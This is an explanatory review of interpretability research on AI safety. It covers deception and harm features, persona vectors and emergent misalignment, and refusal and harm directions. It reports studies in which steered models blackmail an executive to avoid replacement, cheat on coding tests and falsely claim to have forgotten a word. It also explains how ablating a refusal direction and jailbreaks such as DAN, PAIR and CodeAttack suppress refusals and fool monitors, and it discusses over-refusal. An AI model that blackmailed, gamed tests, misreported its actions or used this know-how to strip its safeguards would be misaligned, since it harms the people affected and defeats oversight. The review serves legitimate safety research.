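| Scam emails | Typical scam messages | The model could write a scam email that it would normally refuse to write |

Another feature responds to passages about biological weapons, such as those about making disease agents more harmful. Templeton and colleagues give example passages for this feature but no steering result, so the evidence that it affects the model's behaviour is weaker.

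The steering results show what a feature can make the model do when researchers set the feature outside the range seen in ordinary text. Templeton and colleagues usually had to do this to get interesting results. When they raised a feature for hatred and slurs to 20 times its maximum, the model produced racist text, but they cautioned that this does not mean it would do so in normal use.

A feature's activation strength is also a poor guide to its effect on the model's output. The model completes the sentence "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is" with "Sacramento". Templeton and colleagues removed the active features one at a time to see which ones affected this answer. The features for California and the Los Angeles Lakers were among the five with the largest effect, although they ranked 97th and 70th by activation. They call the example somewhat cherry-picked,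 but it suggests that reading only the most active features could miss important ones. Using a faster approximation of the same method, they found that a general feature for harm contributed most to the word "cannot" at the start of a reply to a request for help making an illegal drug.

Even the largest dictionary was far from complete. Claude 3 Sonnet can list all of London's boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them. Rare concepts were the most likely to be missing. The team estimated that finding a feature for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would take a dictionary with about a billion live features. The model can still represent a concept that has no feature of its own. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together pick out New York City. Failing to find a feature for a dangerous concept is therefore weak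 evidence that the model lacks the concept.

### Reading about lies and telling them

Templeton and colleagues warned against inferring much from the existence of these features. A model can represent the concept of lying without being able to deceive anyone, and even a model with that ability may not use it. The feature labelled "biding time / hiding strength", for example, activates on dialogue about characters waiting for revenge, and the one labelled "treacherous turns" activates on complaints about companies that introduce advertising once they dominate a market.

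Asking Claude about itself activated features for destructive AI, consciousness and ghosts. These results need the same caution, since Templeton and colleagues point out that the model may use a feature for harmful AI simply to explain that it is trained to be harmless.

Researchers have to measure a feature while a model is saying something false to connect it with the model's own deception. In one case study, Templeton and colleagues asked Claude to forget a word. Claude can't do this, but it claimed that it had. A feature for internal conflict was active just before the false answer. When they raised this feature to twice its maximum, Claude revealed the word and explained that it could not forget things. Raising a feature for openness and honesty also produced a truthful answer. This evidence is more relevant to deception than a feature's response to film dialogue, but it comes from a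 single prompt. The conflict feature was already active when Claude gave the false answer, so a monitor could not tell from its presence alone whether the answer was honest.

Truth directions are an earlier example, and they do not always generalise. In Marks and Tegmark's experiments, a direction learned from plain statements could fail on negated statements and on other kinds of statement. Even a truth direction that worked on every kind of statement would not be a lie detector, because a model can produce falsehoods without trying to mislead the user, as when it writes a villain's dialogue.

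### Persona vectors

In 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced a method for finding directions for character traits, called persona vectors. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method needs only a plain-language description of a trait. Researchers prompt the model to show the trait in some answers and suppress it in others, then subtract the mean activations for the second group from those for the first. The activations therefore come from the model acting out the trait, and not just from texts about it.

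According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a 2025 study found vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making things up). Researchers could use these vectors to predict and control changes in a model's character during fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples).

*Where is the Mind?* also offers an explanation. Fine-tuning can have much the same effect as adding a constant vector b to the residual stream whenever the model runs. If b = αv, where v is a persona vector, then fine-tuning is equivalent to steering along v with strength α. Measuring α would show how far the model's character has moved, and subtracting αv would undo the change. Real fine-tuning may also change the model in ways that adding a single vector cannot reproduce.

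A persona vector can cover less than its name suggests. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) followed the "evil" and "sycophantic" vectors through pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The vectors changed most early on and kept changing afterwards. The study also sorted the answers used to derive the "evil" vector by the psychologist Roy Baumeister's roots of evil, and few showed evil that comes from idealism or wounded pride. The vector may therefore be worse at detecting a fanatic's reasoning than other kinds of malice.

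### Persona features and emergent misalignment

Earlier in 2025, Betley and colleagues had fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on deliberately insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect known as emergent misalignment. This let researchers study a model that behaves badly itself, rather than one that is only processing text about bad behaviour.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect with bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. For example, when a user asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. To find out what had changed inside the model, they compared its features before and after fine-tuning:

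1. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on activations from GPT-4o's middle layer.
2. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 prompts that tend to bring out malicious answers, and selected 1,000 features whose average activation had risen.
3. They steered the original model with each of these features and kept the ten that most increased malicious answers while leaving no more than 10% of answers incoherent.
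4. They read the texts that most strongly activated those ten.

The most effective feature, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, activates on quotes from morally questionable characters and on role-play jailbreaks. Raising its activation made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and lowering it suppressed such answers in the misaligned models. Several of the other nine features activate on sarcasm.

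The toxic persona feature seems to track a type of character rather than a subject, because it became more active after training on bad examples in every subject Wang and colleagues tested. The size of the increase perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. When good and bad examples were mixed, the feature was substantially more active once 5% were bad, although tests of the models' answers still showed no misalignment at that point. Mild misalignment appeared with 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code.

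A developer could use such a feature as an early warning, but Wang and colleagues note that their case was fairly easy because they already knew what misbehaviour to look for and a short fine-tuning run had caused it. The feature was also more active in a model that was trained to cheat on coding tasks but scored 0% on their main test of misalignment. This suggests that the feature could be useful more widely.

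Fine-tuning on bad advice also weakens some features. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a follow-up from December 2025, identified the feature whose activation fell the most. It responds to clear, practical explanations, and in conversations it is most active at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Restoring it reduced misaligned answers to below 1% in every misaligned model. Lowering features of this kind in the original model often produced few malicious answers, so losing the helpful persona may not be enough to make a model malicious.

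In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis on four open-weight models from Meta, Alibaba and Google. The most powerful feature, found in Google's Gemma 3 27B, responds to attempts to bring out an "evil" assistant. Amplifying it made up to 62% of the model's answers misaligned, whereas fine-tuning on bad advice produced at most 35% in any of the models. Only about 20% of the features they selected as promising produced any misalignment.

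To rule out mere disruption of the model, Vetter and colleagues also steered with randomly chosen features whose activation had risen in the same way. They recorded the highest misalignment rate that each feature produced while keeping incoherent answers to 10% or less. The averages for three of the models were:

| Model | Features chosen by label | Random features |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.63% | 0.06% |
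| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.22% | 0.06% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.28% | 0.20% |

The averages are low because most of the chosen features had little effect. But the difference shows that the labels carried some information about behaviour, and that disruption alone does not explain the result.

Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the effective features, and found stories about villains, domination and harmful agents. Models reliably became malicious when fine-tuned on questions and answers that a language model had written from this material, but not when fine-tuned on the human-written documents themselves. So training on text that activates a persona feature is not enough to make a model adopt the persona. One possible reason is that the assistant speaks as a villain in the question-and-answer pairs, whereas the stories only describe villains.

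### Fear, desperation and calm in Claude Sonnet 4.5

A direction for fear could show whether a model has recognised a danger that the prompt does not name. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for directions for 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each emotion, they had the model write 1,200 short stories about characters who felt it. They averaged the activations over each emotion's stories, subtracted the average across all emotions, and removed the main directions along which emotionally neutral text varies.

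Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether the directions respond to more than emotional words by writing prompts that differ only in a number. In one example, a user mentions taking a dose of Tylenol (paracetamol) for back pain. Anthropic's summary of the research, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), reports that the "afraid" direction becomes more active and the "calm" direction less active as the dose rises to life-threatening levels.

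In a second prompt, the user reports feeling great after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams and asks for help getting more. The early layers show no systematic difference between the two doses. In later layers, the "terrified" direction is more active for the higher dose, although the user sounds happy in both cases. At least in these examples, then, fear-like representations rise with the danger of the situation rather than following the user's mood. Part of the effect may come from the model preparing a worried reply, since the difference is largest just before the reply begins and activity at that point predicts the reply's emotional tone well.

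A test with negation gave a similar result. In early layers, an emotion's direction responds about equally whether the text says a user is feeling that emotion or "not feeling" it. By the late layers, the direction is nearly inactive for the negated version. A monitor that reads early layers could therefore flag fear when the text only mentions it.

Sofroniew and colleagues tested the effect on behaviour in two situations. In the first, the model plays an email assistant that learns it is about to be replaced, and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The researchers used an earlier version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the released version recognises the scenario as a test too often to attempt blackmail. In the second, the model has to write code that passes tests it cannot meet honestly. They steered with a strength of 0.05, or one-twentieth of the average length of the activations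 at that layer. These are the results for one blackmail scenario and one coding task:

| Steering | Blackmail | Cheating on the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| More "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Less "calm" | 66% | 100% |
| Less "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| More "calm" | 0% | 0% |

Across seven coding tasks, cheating rose from about 5% with strong steering away from "desperate" to about 70% with strong steering towards it. Steering towards either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so disturbing the model or making it more negative does not by itself explain the increase with "desperate".

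In the cheating example described in detail, steering towards "desperate" left no clear sign of emotion in the model's written reasoning, so someone who read only that text would have missed what was driving the behaviour. Steering towards "calm" reduced blackmail and cheating, but it also made the model more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear.

Reading these directions is harder than steering with them, because the same direction responds to anyone's emotion. In the blackmail scenario, the "desperate" direction was very active when the model read the executive's plea to keep the affair secret, and active again when the model, playing the assistant, planned its threat. A monitor would need to track who is speaking to tell the two apart. Sofroniew and colleagues also tried to train a probe for a speaker's lasting emotional state, including unexpressed emotions. The probe did well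 on held-out examples of the training conversations, but the researchers did not trust it because the ordinary documents that activated it most had little emotional content.

The researchers who found emotion directions in Claude call them "functional emotions", meaning patterns of behaviour modelled on human emotion, and do not claim that the model feels anything. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) argues that the comparison with human emotion holds only in part. Human emotions have variable neural signatures, whereas the directions in Claude are consistent and discrete. Emotions in living things also reorganise attention, motivation and the speed of decisions, and the paper finds no such reorganisation in Claude. The objection is about what to call the directions and does not affect the steering results.

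### A catalogue of harmful content

In *Safe-SAIL*, Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) labelled 1,758 safety-related features in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, to map harmful content in much finer detail. The features cover pornography, politics, violence and terror.

Weng and colleagues tested features on 10,000 pairs of queries. One query in each pair contained a concept such as violence, and a language model had rewritten the other to remove the concept while keeping the rest of the wording as similar as possible. They kept features that exceeded a threshold on both precision and recall. For example, a feature that fires on 40 of 100 violent queries and 5 of the 100 rewritten ones would have a precision of 40/45, or 89%, and a recall of 40%.

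The pairs rule out features that respond only to sentence structure or the surrounding topic. They are weaker evidence that a feature is abstract, because removing a concept from a sentence usually means removing the words for it, so a feature for a single slang term could pass the test. Some labels are narrow, such as those for the web addresses of adult sites or for adult titles in Chinese. Others seem more abstract. In the paper's illustration, a question about selling one's daughter activates a feature for trade in an early layer and one for human trafficking in a later layer.

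The number of features depends heavily on the SAE. Weng and colleagues trained several on the MLP output of one layer, changing only how many features could be active at once:

| Active features | Reconstruction error | Safety features found |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0346 | 366 |
| 200 | 0.0191 | 1,160 |
| 500 | 0.0125 | 775 |
| 1,000 | 0.0061 | 264 |
| 2,000 | 0.0004 | 0 |

The SAE that rebuilt the activations most accurately had no usable safety features. Weng and colleagues suggest that when more features can be active at once, fewer specialise in rare subjects such as violence. The total of 1,758 therefore depends partly on how they set up the SAEs, and is not a count of the safety concepts in the model.

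The labels are also approximate. Weng and colleagues tried three labelling models and ran the usual test, which uses a feature's label to predict its activity. The best model's labels had an average correlation of 0.33. About 80% of the labels scored above 0.2, which they treat as interpretable. Because the labels come from the texts that activate each feature, a label such as "human trafficking" describes what the model is reading about. It would take a steering or ablation experiment to find out whether the feature makes the model more likely to help with a request about trafficking or to refuse it.

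## Is recognising a harmful request the same as refusing it?

A safety-trained model usually refuses requests that it represents as harmful and answers the rest. For ordinary prompts, a direction that separates harmful from harmless requests will therefore also separate refused from accepted ones. To test whether the model represents harm and refusal separately, researchers need cases where it answers a harmful request, as in a successful jailbreak, or refuses a harmless one.

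### One direction that controls refusal

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed the difference in mean activations between 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They used activations from the tokens after the instruction, which mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the assistant's. This produced many candidate directions, and they kept the one that changed refusal most effectively while changing other behaviour least.

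Each answer received two scores. The refusal score checks for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry". The safety score comes from Llama Guard 2, a model trained to detect harmful content. The safety score is needed because a gibberish answer is not a refusal but gives no dangerous help either.

Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. When Arditi and colleagues ablated the direction, refusals fell and unsafe answers became common. When they added the direction while the models processed 100 harmless instructions, the models began to refuse those too. For example, Gemma 7B declined to give three benefits of yoga, saying that yoga can be dangerous.

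Adding the direction may have made the model treat yoga as harmful and therefore refuse, or it may have triggered the refusal directly, after which the model wrote a reason for it. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because the direction came from comparing harmful requests that the models nearly always refuse with harmless ones that they nearly always answer.

### What "a single direction" still means

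Arditi and colleagues selected one effective direction per model, which leaves open whether others would work as well. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for more such directions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. To qualify, a direction had to make refusal steadily more likely as more of it was added, and removing it had to reduce refusals of harmful requests while leaving answers to harmless ones unchanged.

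They found whole regions of such directions, shaped like cones. A two-dimensional cone has two perpendicular edges, b₁ and b₂, and contains every direction of the form

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂, where λ₁ and λ₂ are not negative (and not both zero).

If b₁ = (1, 0) and b₂ = (0, 1), the cone contains (0.6, 0.8) but not (0.6, −0.8). The second vector would strengthen refusal along b₁ and weaken it along b₂. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones with up to five dimensions in every model they tested. They checked each cone by sampling 256 directions from it, and more of these directions were weak in cones with more dimensions. Larger Qwen models supported cones with more dimensions than smaller Qwen models did.

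The edges of a cone could still be several ways of reaching one mechanism. Perpendicular directions can depend on each other, because a later layer can read one and write to the other. Suppose a model has refusal directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and an activation of (2, 1). Removing the first direction leaves (0, 1), so the strength of the second is still 1. But if the next layer adds half of the first number to the second, the second number becomes 2 in the normal run and only 1 after the removal. Wollschläger and colleagues saw this kind of effect in practice. When they removed either of two perpendicular refusal directions, the other became weaker in later layers.

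Wollschläger and colleagues therefore set a stricter standard, called representational independence. Two directions meet it if removing either one leaves the other equally strong at every layer, as measured by its cosine similarity with the activations (the dot product after scaling both vectors to length 1). Several refusal directions met this standard. Each new one tended to have less effect than the one before, but in Gemma 2 2B, removing several together did more than removing one. This is good evidence that they contribute separately. However, the search used the same target answers for every direction, so it may have missed mechanisms that produce other kinds of refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues also cite a study from the same year in which Pan and colleagues found multiple independent refusal directions.

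The difference-in-means direction also captures something besides refusal. Removing it from Gemma 2 9B lowered the model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, from 61.1 to 52.8. Removing the direction that Wollschläger and colleagues optimised lowered the score only to 56.7.

The 2024 result still holds: changing one well-chosen direction was enough to change most refusals in those 13 models. But the models may also store refusal along other directions, and that direction may represent other things too.

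### Harm and refusal at different tokens

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked for cases where a model's behaviour did not match the request. They compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, after the markers that close the user's turn. At each position, they located one cluster of activations for refused harmful requests and another for accepted harmless ones, then checked which cluster the mismatched requests were closer to.

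| Request | Closer cluster at the end of the instruction | Closer cluster at the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | Refused harmful | Accepted harmless |
| Harmless but refused | Accepted harmless | Refused harmful |

At the end of the instruction, activations clustered by whether the request was harmful, but a few tokens later they clustered by whether the model would refuse it. Arditi and colleagues had taken their direction from these later tokens, which helps explain why it controlled refusal so well.

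Zhao and colleagues computed a harm direction from the end of the instruction and a refusal direction from the end of the prompt. In Llama 2, the two directions were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 according to their slides. Yet adding either one made models refuse harmless requests. To tell their roles apart, the researchers needed a task where recognising harm and refusing would lead to different words.

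In their "reply inversion" task, the prompt describes a request and asks whether it could cause harm. The model has to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. For a harmful request, the correct answer is therefore the one that sounds like agreement. The slides give these examples:

| Request | Normal answer | After changing the harm direction | After adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
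| Make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

Adding the harm direction makes a model refuse a harmless request, but makes it say "Certainly" when asked whether the request is dangerous. The direction therefore cannot merely be promoting words of refusal.

The results for the refusal direction are harder to interpret. Zhao and colleagues take the unchanged "No" for the cake as a sign that the model's judgement of harm has not changed. But "No" is also a typical refusal word, so the direction could be pushing the model towards the answer it would have given anyway. The bomb example supports this reading, because adding the refusal direction changes a correct "Certainly" to "No". When a reader raised a similar point, Zhao and colleagues replied that the direction may work in a shallow way, by producing refusal words, and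 may not represent a decision to decline.

The harm signal also stayed largely the same when Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, tested 12 small open models, including base models, which had never learned to refuse, and models whose refusal had been removed. Directions fitted to 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples separated the two kinds of request with an average AUROC of 0.982. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

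### Harm features that drive refusal features

If harm and refusal are separate, the model must connect them somehow. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for this connection in the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, using the public Gemma Scope and Llama Scope dictionaries. They sorted features into harm and refusal as follows:

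1. They selected features whose directions were close to the refusal direction.
2. They estimated how much each one affected whether the reply began with "I", as in "I cannot help with that".
3. They repeated this for seven categories of harmful request and compared the resulting lists.

The seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama that appeared for every category became the refusal set. Features that appeared for only some categories became the harm set, because a feature specific to drugs or violence probably represents the subject.

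Suppressing the harm features reduced the activity of the refusal features by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama. Suppressing a much larger set of random features reduced it by 5% and 19%. The probability that the reply would begin with "I" also fell much more when the harm features were suppressed than when the random features were. In Llama, suppressing the harm features while holding the refusal features at their normal values had little effect on refusal. We would expect this if harm features work mainly by activating refusal features.

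The refusal features were most active on the markers at the end of the prompt. This agrees with Zhao and colleagues' findings and, as Yeo and colleagues note, with the pathways Anthropic traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

However, this sorting rule would count a general danger feature as a refusal feature, because it would appear in all seven categories. The harm set also leaves out any representation of harm that isn't close to the refusal direction, because all the candidates were close to it from the start. The experiment shows that subject-specific features drive shared ones, which fits a path from harm to refusal but doesn't prove that each set represents only what its name suggests.

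### Where the two directions separate

How separate the harm and refusal directions are also depends on the layer. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) computed both directions at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The cosine similarity between them was highest around layer 12 and lowest in layers 20 to 28. A researcher who measures harm in the middle layers is therefore partly measuring refusal too, while in late layers a request can activate one direction with little effect on the other.

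Chua and colleagues then looked for both concepts in the model's responses, averaging the activations over the first 32 tokens of each response. They used the difference between harmful and harmless responses as the harm direction, and the difference between refusals and harmful responses as the refusal direction. At layer 12, all four directions (two from the prompt and two from the response) lay close to a single line. At layer 27, the two harm directions were still similar to each other, as were the two refusal directions, but the harm directions were nearly perpendicular to the refusal directions. Chua and colleagues found the same structure in five families of models.

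### What jailbreaks suppress

Because the two directions can separate, a jailbreak could suppress refusal while leaving the harm signal intact.

Role-play jailbreaks fit this account well. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form. They took the average difference between the activations for the two kinds of request, first without role-play (r) and then within it (δ). Their score measures how much of the original difference remains:

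score = (δ · r) / (r · r)

For example, if r = (2, 0) and δ = (1.5, 0.4), the score is 3/4 = 0.75, so the role-play has preserved three-quarters of the difference in the direction of r. A score near zero means almost none of it remains.

Chowdhury and colleagues measured this in the late layers of three models, at the request and at the tokens that introduce the reply. When role-play stopped a model from refusing, the score was between 0.75 and 0.80 at the request but only 0.09 to 0.14 at the start of the reply. When the model still refused, the score at the start of the reply was 0.26 to 0.30. Restoring the missing difference there brought refusals back, and in the best settings it did so for every request. The researchers computed and tested this correction on the same requests, so the perfect result is weak evidence of how well it would work on new ones.

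Most of the difference had disappeared by the start of the reply, even when the model refused. A fairly weak signal can therefore be enough for a refusal, so the score does not work like a switch. For the Llama and Qwen models, the role-play prompts lacked the standard system message that the plain prompts had, which could have affected the scores. That difference can't explain the result for Gemma, which showed the same pattern with no system message in either case.

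Other jailbreaks weaken the harm signal itself. Chua and colleagues examined successful examples of three well-known attacks:

| Attack | Harm direction in the prompt | Refusal direction in the prompt | Both directions in the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAN, which gives the model a persona | Active | Suppressed | Strongly active |
| PAIR, which rewords the request | Suppressed | Active | Strongly active |
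| CodeAttack, which disguises the request as code | Suppressed | Suppressed | Moderately active |

Only DAN fits the account in which the model recognises a danger but that recognition fails to trigger a refusal. A monitor that read harm from the prompt would probably miss the other two attacks. PAIR also counts against the idea that the refusal direction determines what a model does, since the model complied even though the direction was active. Arditi and colleagues found that a fourth kind of attack, which adds apparently meaningless text to the request, suppresses the refusal direction.

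The effect of the same prompts can also differ between models. Yeo and colleagues used disguised requests from WildJailbreak and compared each one with a version that stated the request openly and that the model refused. These are the average falls in feature activity caused by the disguise:

| Model and outcome | Refusal features | Harm features |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, jailbreak succeeded | 73% | 49% |
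| Gemma, jailbreak failed | 18% | 30% |
| Llama, jailbreak succeeded | 40% | 10% |
| Llama, jailbreak failed | 10% | 5% |

In Llama, successful disguises reduced refusal much more than harm. In Gemma, they greatly reduced both.

*Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2026) provides the broadest evidence that jailbreaks suppress a model's representation of harm. The study tested 26 types of jailbreak on seven models. In most of the models, successful jailbreaks made activations at the end of the instruction less similar to the harm direction. But the jailbreaks that reduced this similarity the most were not the most successful. One type succeeded about 96% of the time on a Qwen model despite a fairly small reduction.

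To test whether the reduction matters, Ball and colleagues computed a vector for each type of jailbreak, equal to the average change that it causes in the activations. They subtracted these vectors while models processed jailbreaks that had previously worked. They then repeated the test after taking the harm direction out of the vectors, and again with a random vector. The table shows how many of the jailbreaks still succeeded:

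| Model | Jailbreak vectors | Vectors without the harm direction | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2.3% | 48.0% | 66.2% |
| Vicuna 7B | 2.4% | 39.7% | 56.5% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.1% | 29.6% | 61.3% |
| MPT 7B | 4.5% | 6.6% | 71.4% |

Subtracting a vector that weakens the harm signal restores that signal. In the first three models, the vectors were far less effective at stopping jailbreaks without their harm component, so suppressing the harm signal seems to be a large part of how those jailbreaks succeed. It can't be the whole explanation, because the vectors without that component still stopped more jailbreaks than a random vector did. In MPT 7B, removing the harm component made almost no difference.

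Ball and colleagues measured a reduced harm signal in jailbreak prompts, while Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreak prompts remain in the harmful cluster. These findings conflict less than they appear to. Suppose harmless requests average 0 along the harm direction and openly harmful ones average 1. A jailbreak that scores 0.7 has a reduced harm signal but is still closer to the harmful average than to the harmless one. Ball and colleagues also used middle layers. If the harm and refusal signals overlap there in their models, as they do in Llama 3.1 8B, some of the reduction they attribute to the harm signal may be a reduction in the refusal signal.

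### Why a harm signal is not proof of a belief

Researchers often describe these results in terms of what a model believes or knows. Zhao and colleagues say that a model "internally" believes a request to be harmful when its activation is closer to the harmful cluster than to the harmless one. This definition is clear and measurable, but an activation could fall in the harmful cluster for reasons that have little to do with understanding harm.

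A direction may separate harmful prompts from harmless ones by their wording, since the harmful prompts in a dataset may share vocabulary and sentence patterns that the harmless ones lack. *Harmfulness directions in Olmo*, a study of the open model Olmo 3 7B, found that high AUROC scores are often misleading when the test prompts resemble the training prompts. The researchers checked for this by having a language model rewrite the test prompts with different vocabulary but the same meaning. A score such as Llorente-Saguer's 0.982 is more convincing if it stays high when the wording changes.

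A model may also have no single belief about harm. In the Olmo study, different kinds of harm had related but distinct directions. Zhao and colleagues likewise found that harm directions can vary between categories of risk, while refusal directions were more alike. A model could therefore recognise one kind of danger well and another badly, and an average over mixed prompts would hide the difference.

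In the reply inversion task, changing the harm direction changes what the model says about a request, so the direction is not just a by-product of other processing. But researchers add or subtract the direction artificially in this task, and any harm signal that remains during a jailbreak may be too weak to have the same effect. A probe could then read the signal even though the model doesn't use it.

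Chua and colleagues conclude that a model recognises harmful content while writing it, even when it failed to recognise the request as harmful. This conclusion needs particular caution because the model's input by then also includes its own answer, which may state openly what the prompt disguised. A direction computed from harmful text should respond to harmful text, just as the features for lying in Claude 3 Sonnet respond to stories about liars. Chua and colleagues also measured each kind of response at the token where its signal was strongest, which makes a signal easier to find. The result is still useful for monitoring, which only requires a reliable warning, but it is weaker evidence that the model knew it was doing something wrong and carried on.

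Chua and colleagues leave open the case where an attack removes both the harm signal from the prompt and the refusal signal from the response. They describe such a model as "genuinely deceived". Strengthening the link between harm and refusal would not help, because there would be no harm signal to trigger a refusal.

### Refusing harmless requests

Over-refusal is the opposite error, in which a model declines a safe request. Benchmarks such as XSTest measure it with harmless questions that sound dangerous, like how to kill a Python process. Wollschläger and colleagues cite research that attributes over-refusal to models relying on individual words as a shortcut.

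A model could refuse a harmless request because it represents the request as harmful, or because something triggers a refusal without a harm signal. The clusters that Zhao and colleagues found suggest the second explanation for many of their examples. At the end of the instruction, the refused harmless requests were closer to other harmless requests, and they moved towards the refused cluster only at the end of the prompt. In these cases, teaching the model more about what is harmful may not help much, since it already separates these requests from harmful ones.

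Strengthening refusal directly can make over-refusal much worse. Chowdhury and colleagues computed the average change in activations caused by one part of a role-play prompt, then reversed it. This reduced harmful answers to held-out requests in all four models they tested, but it also raised refusals of the matching harmless requests by 33.5 percentage points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma. Reversing the change made the models more cautious in general without restoring their ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

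Chua and colleagues tried to avoid this by training models to activate harm and refusal together on harmful prompts and neither on harmless ones. Their method, HARC (short for Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling), does this in both the prompt and the response. They compared it with several alternatives, including ordinary training on examples of refusals and RepBend, a method that changes activations more broadly. The figures show the average success rate of four jailbreaks and the share of harmless XSTest questions that each model refused:

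| Training | Llama 3.1 8B: jailbreaks | Llama 3.1 8B: harmless refused | Qwen2.5 7B: jailbreaks | Qwen2.5 7B: harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 43.0% | 10.9% | 63.2% | 9.1% |
| Refusal examples | 15.7% | 23.9% | 25.7% | 33.9% |
| RepBend | 7.8% | 87.8% | 1.9% | 100% |
| HARC | 9.2% | 3.5% | 13.3% | 2.6% |

RepBend's low jailbreak rate on Qwen means little, because the model refused every harmless question in the test. HARC made both models much harder to jailbreak and reduced over-refusal on XSTest. But on CoCoNot, another over-refusal test, it raised Llama's rate slightly, from 7.4% to 8.1%.

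On Llama, HARC cut PAIR's success rate from 47% to 6% but CodeAttack's only from 35% to 29%. This difference would be expected if jailbreaks work by disconnecting refusal from harm and CodeAttack leaves little harm signal to connect. But the pattern is not specific to linking the two directions, because ordinary training on the same refusal examples cut PAIR's rate to 4.7% and did even worse than HARC against CodeAttack.

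HARC's clearer advantage over ordinary refusal training is that its models refuse fewer harmless questions. Some of this may come from a separate part of the training that keeps answers to harmless prompts close to the original model's. The link between harm and refusal also seems to matter, because versions of HARC that made this link only in the prompt or only in the response refused more harmless questions than the full method.

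## What happens between a dangerous prompt and the answer?

Studies of harm and refusal directions usually average over many prompts. They show that a harm signal tends to lead to a refusal, but not how a particular request leads to a particular reply. To trace that process, researchers use attribution graphs, which map how features influenced other features and the output on a single prompt. Anthropic's researchers used these graphs to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024, refused some dangerous requests and partly answered another. They later extended the method to explain why the same model gives wrong answers to users who say they mean harm.

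### How an attribution graph works

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) build the graphs from a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP's output at that layer and every later one. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features. Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder produces a "replacement model" whose parts people can label.

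The replacement model is imperfect. In tests on a smaller, 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on about 50% of prompts. The researchers therefore add back the reconstruction error for each prompt they study. This error is the part of the MLP's output that the features do not reproduce. They also copy the original model's attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. With these corrections, the replacement's output matches the original's exactly, although the two models could still compute it differently.

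The graph has four kinds of node: the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the reconstruction errors and the possible next tokens. The edge from one feature to another has a simple formula:

edge = strength of the source feature × weight of its connection to the target

A feature's total input is the sum of the edges that reach it, and the feature fires if this sum passes its threshold. Here is an invented example for a "harmful request" feature with a threshold of 1.5:

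| Source | Strength | Weight | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Weapon" feature | 2 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| "User is asking for something" feature | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reconstruction error | – | – | 0.3 |

The edges add up to 2.0, so the feature activates. Without the "weapon" feature they would add up to only 0.8, and it would stay inactive. The reconstruction error supplies 0.3, or 15% of the input. Nobody can trace that part further back, because error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones.

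Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues prune it, typically removing about nine-tenths of the nodes, which reduces the behaviour the graph explains by about 20%. They then group features with related labels by hand and test the simplified account by changing those features in the original model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives a harmless example. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin", and the graph runs from "Dallas" features through "Texas" features to the answer. When the researchers replaced the "Texas" features with "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

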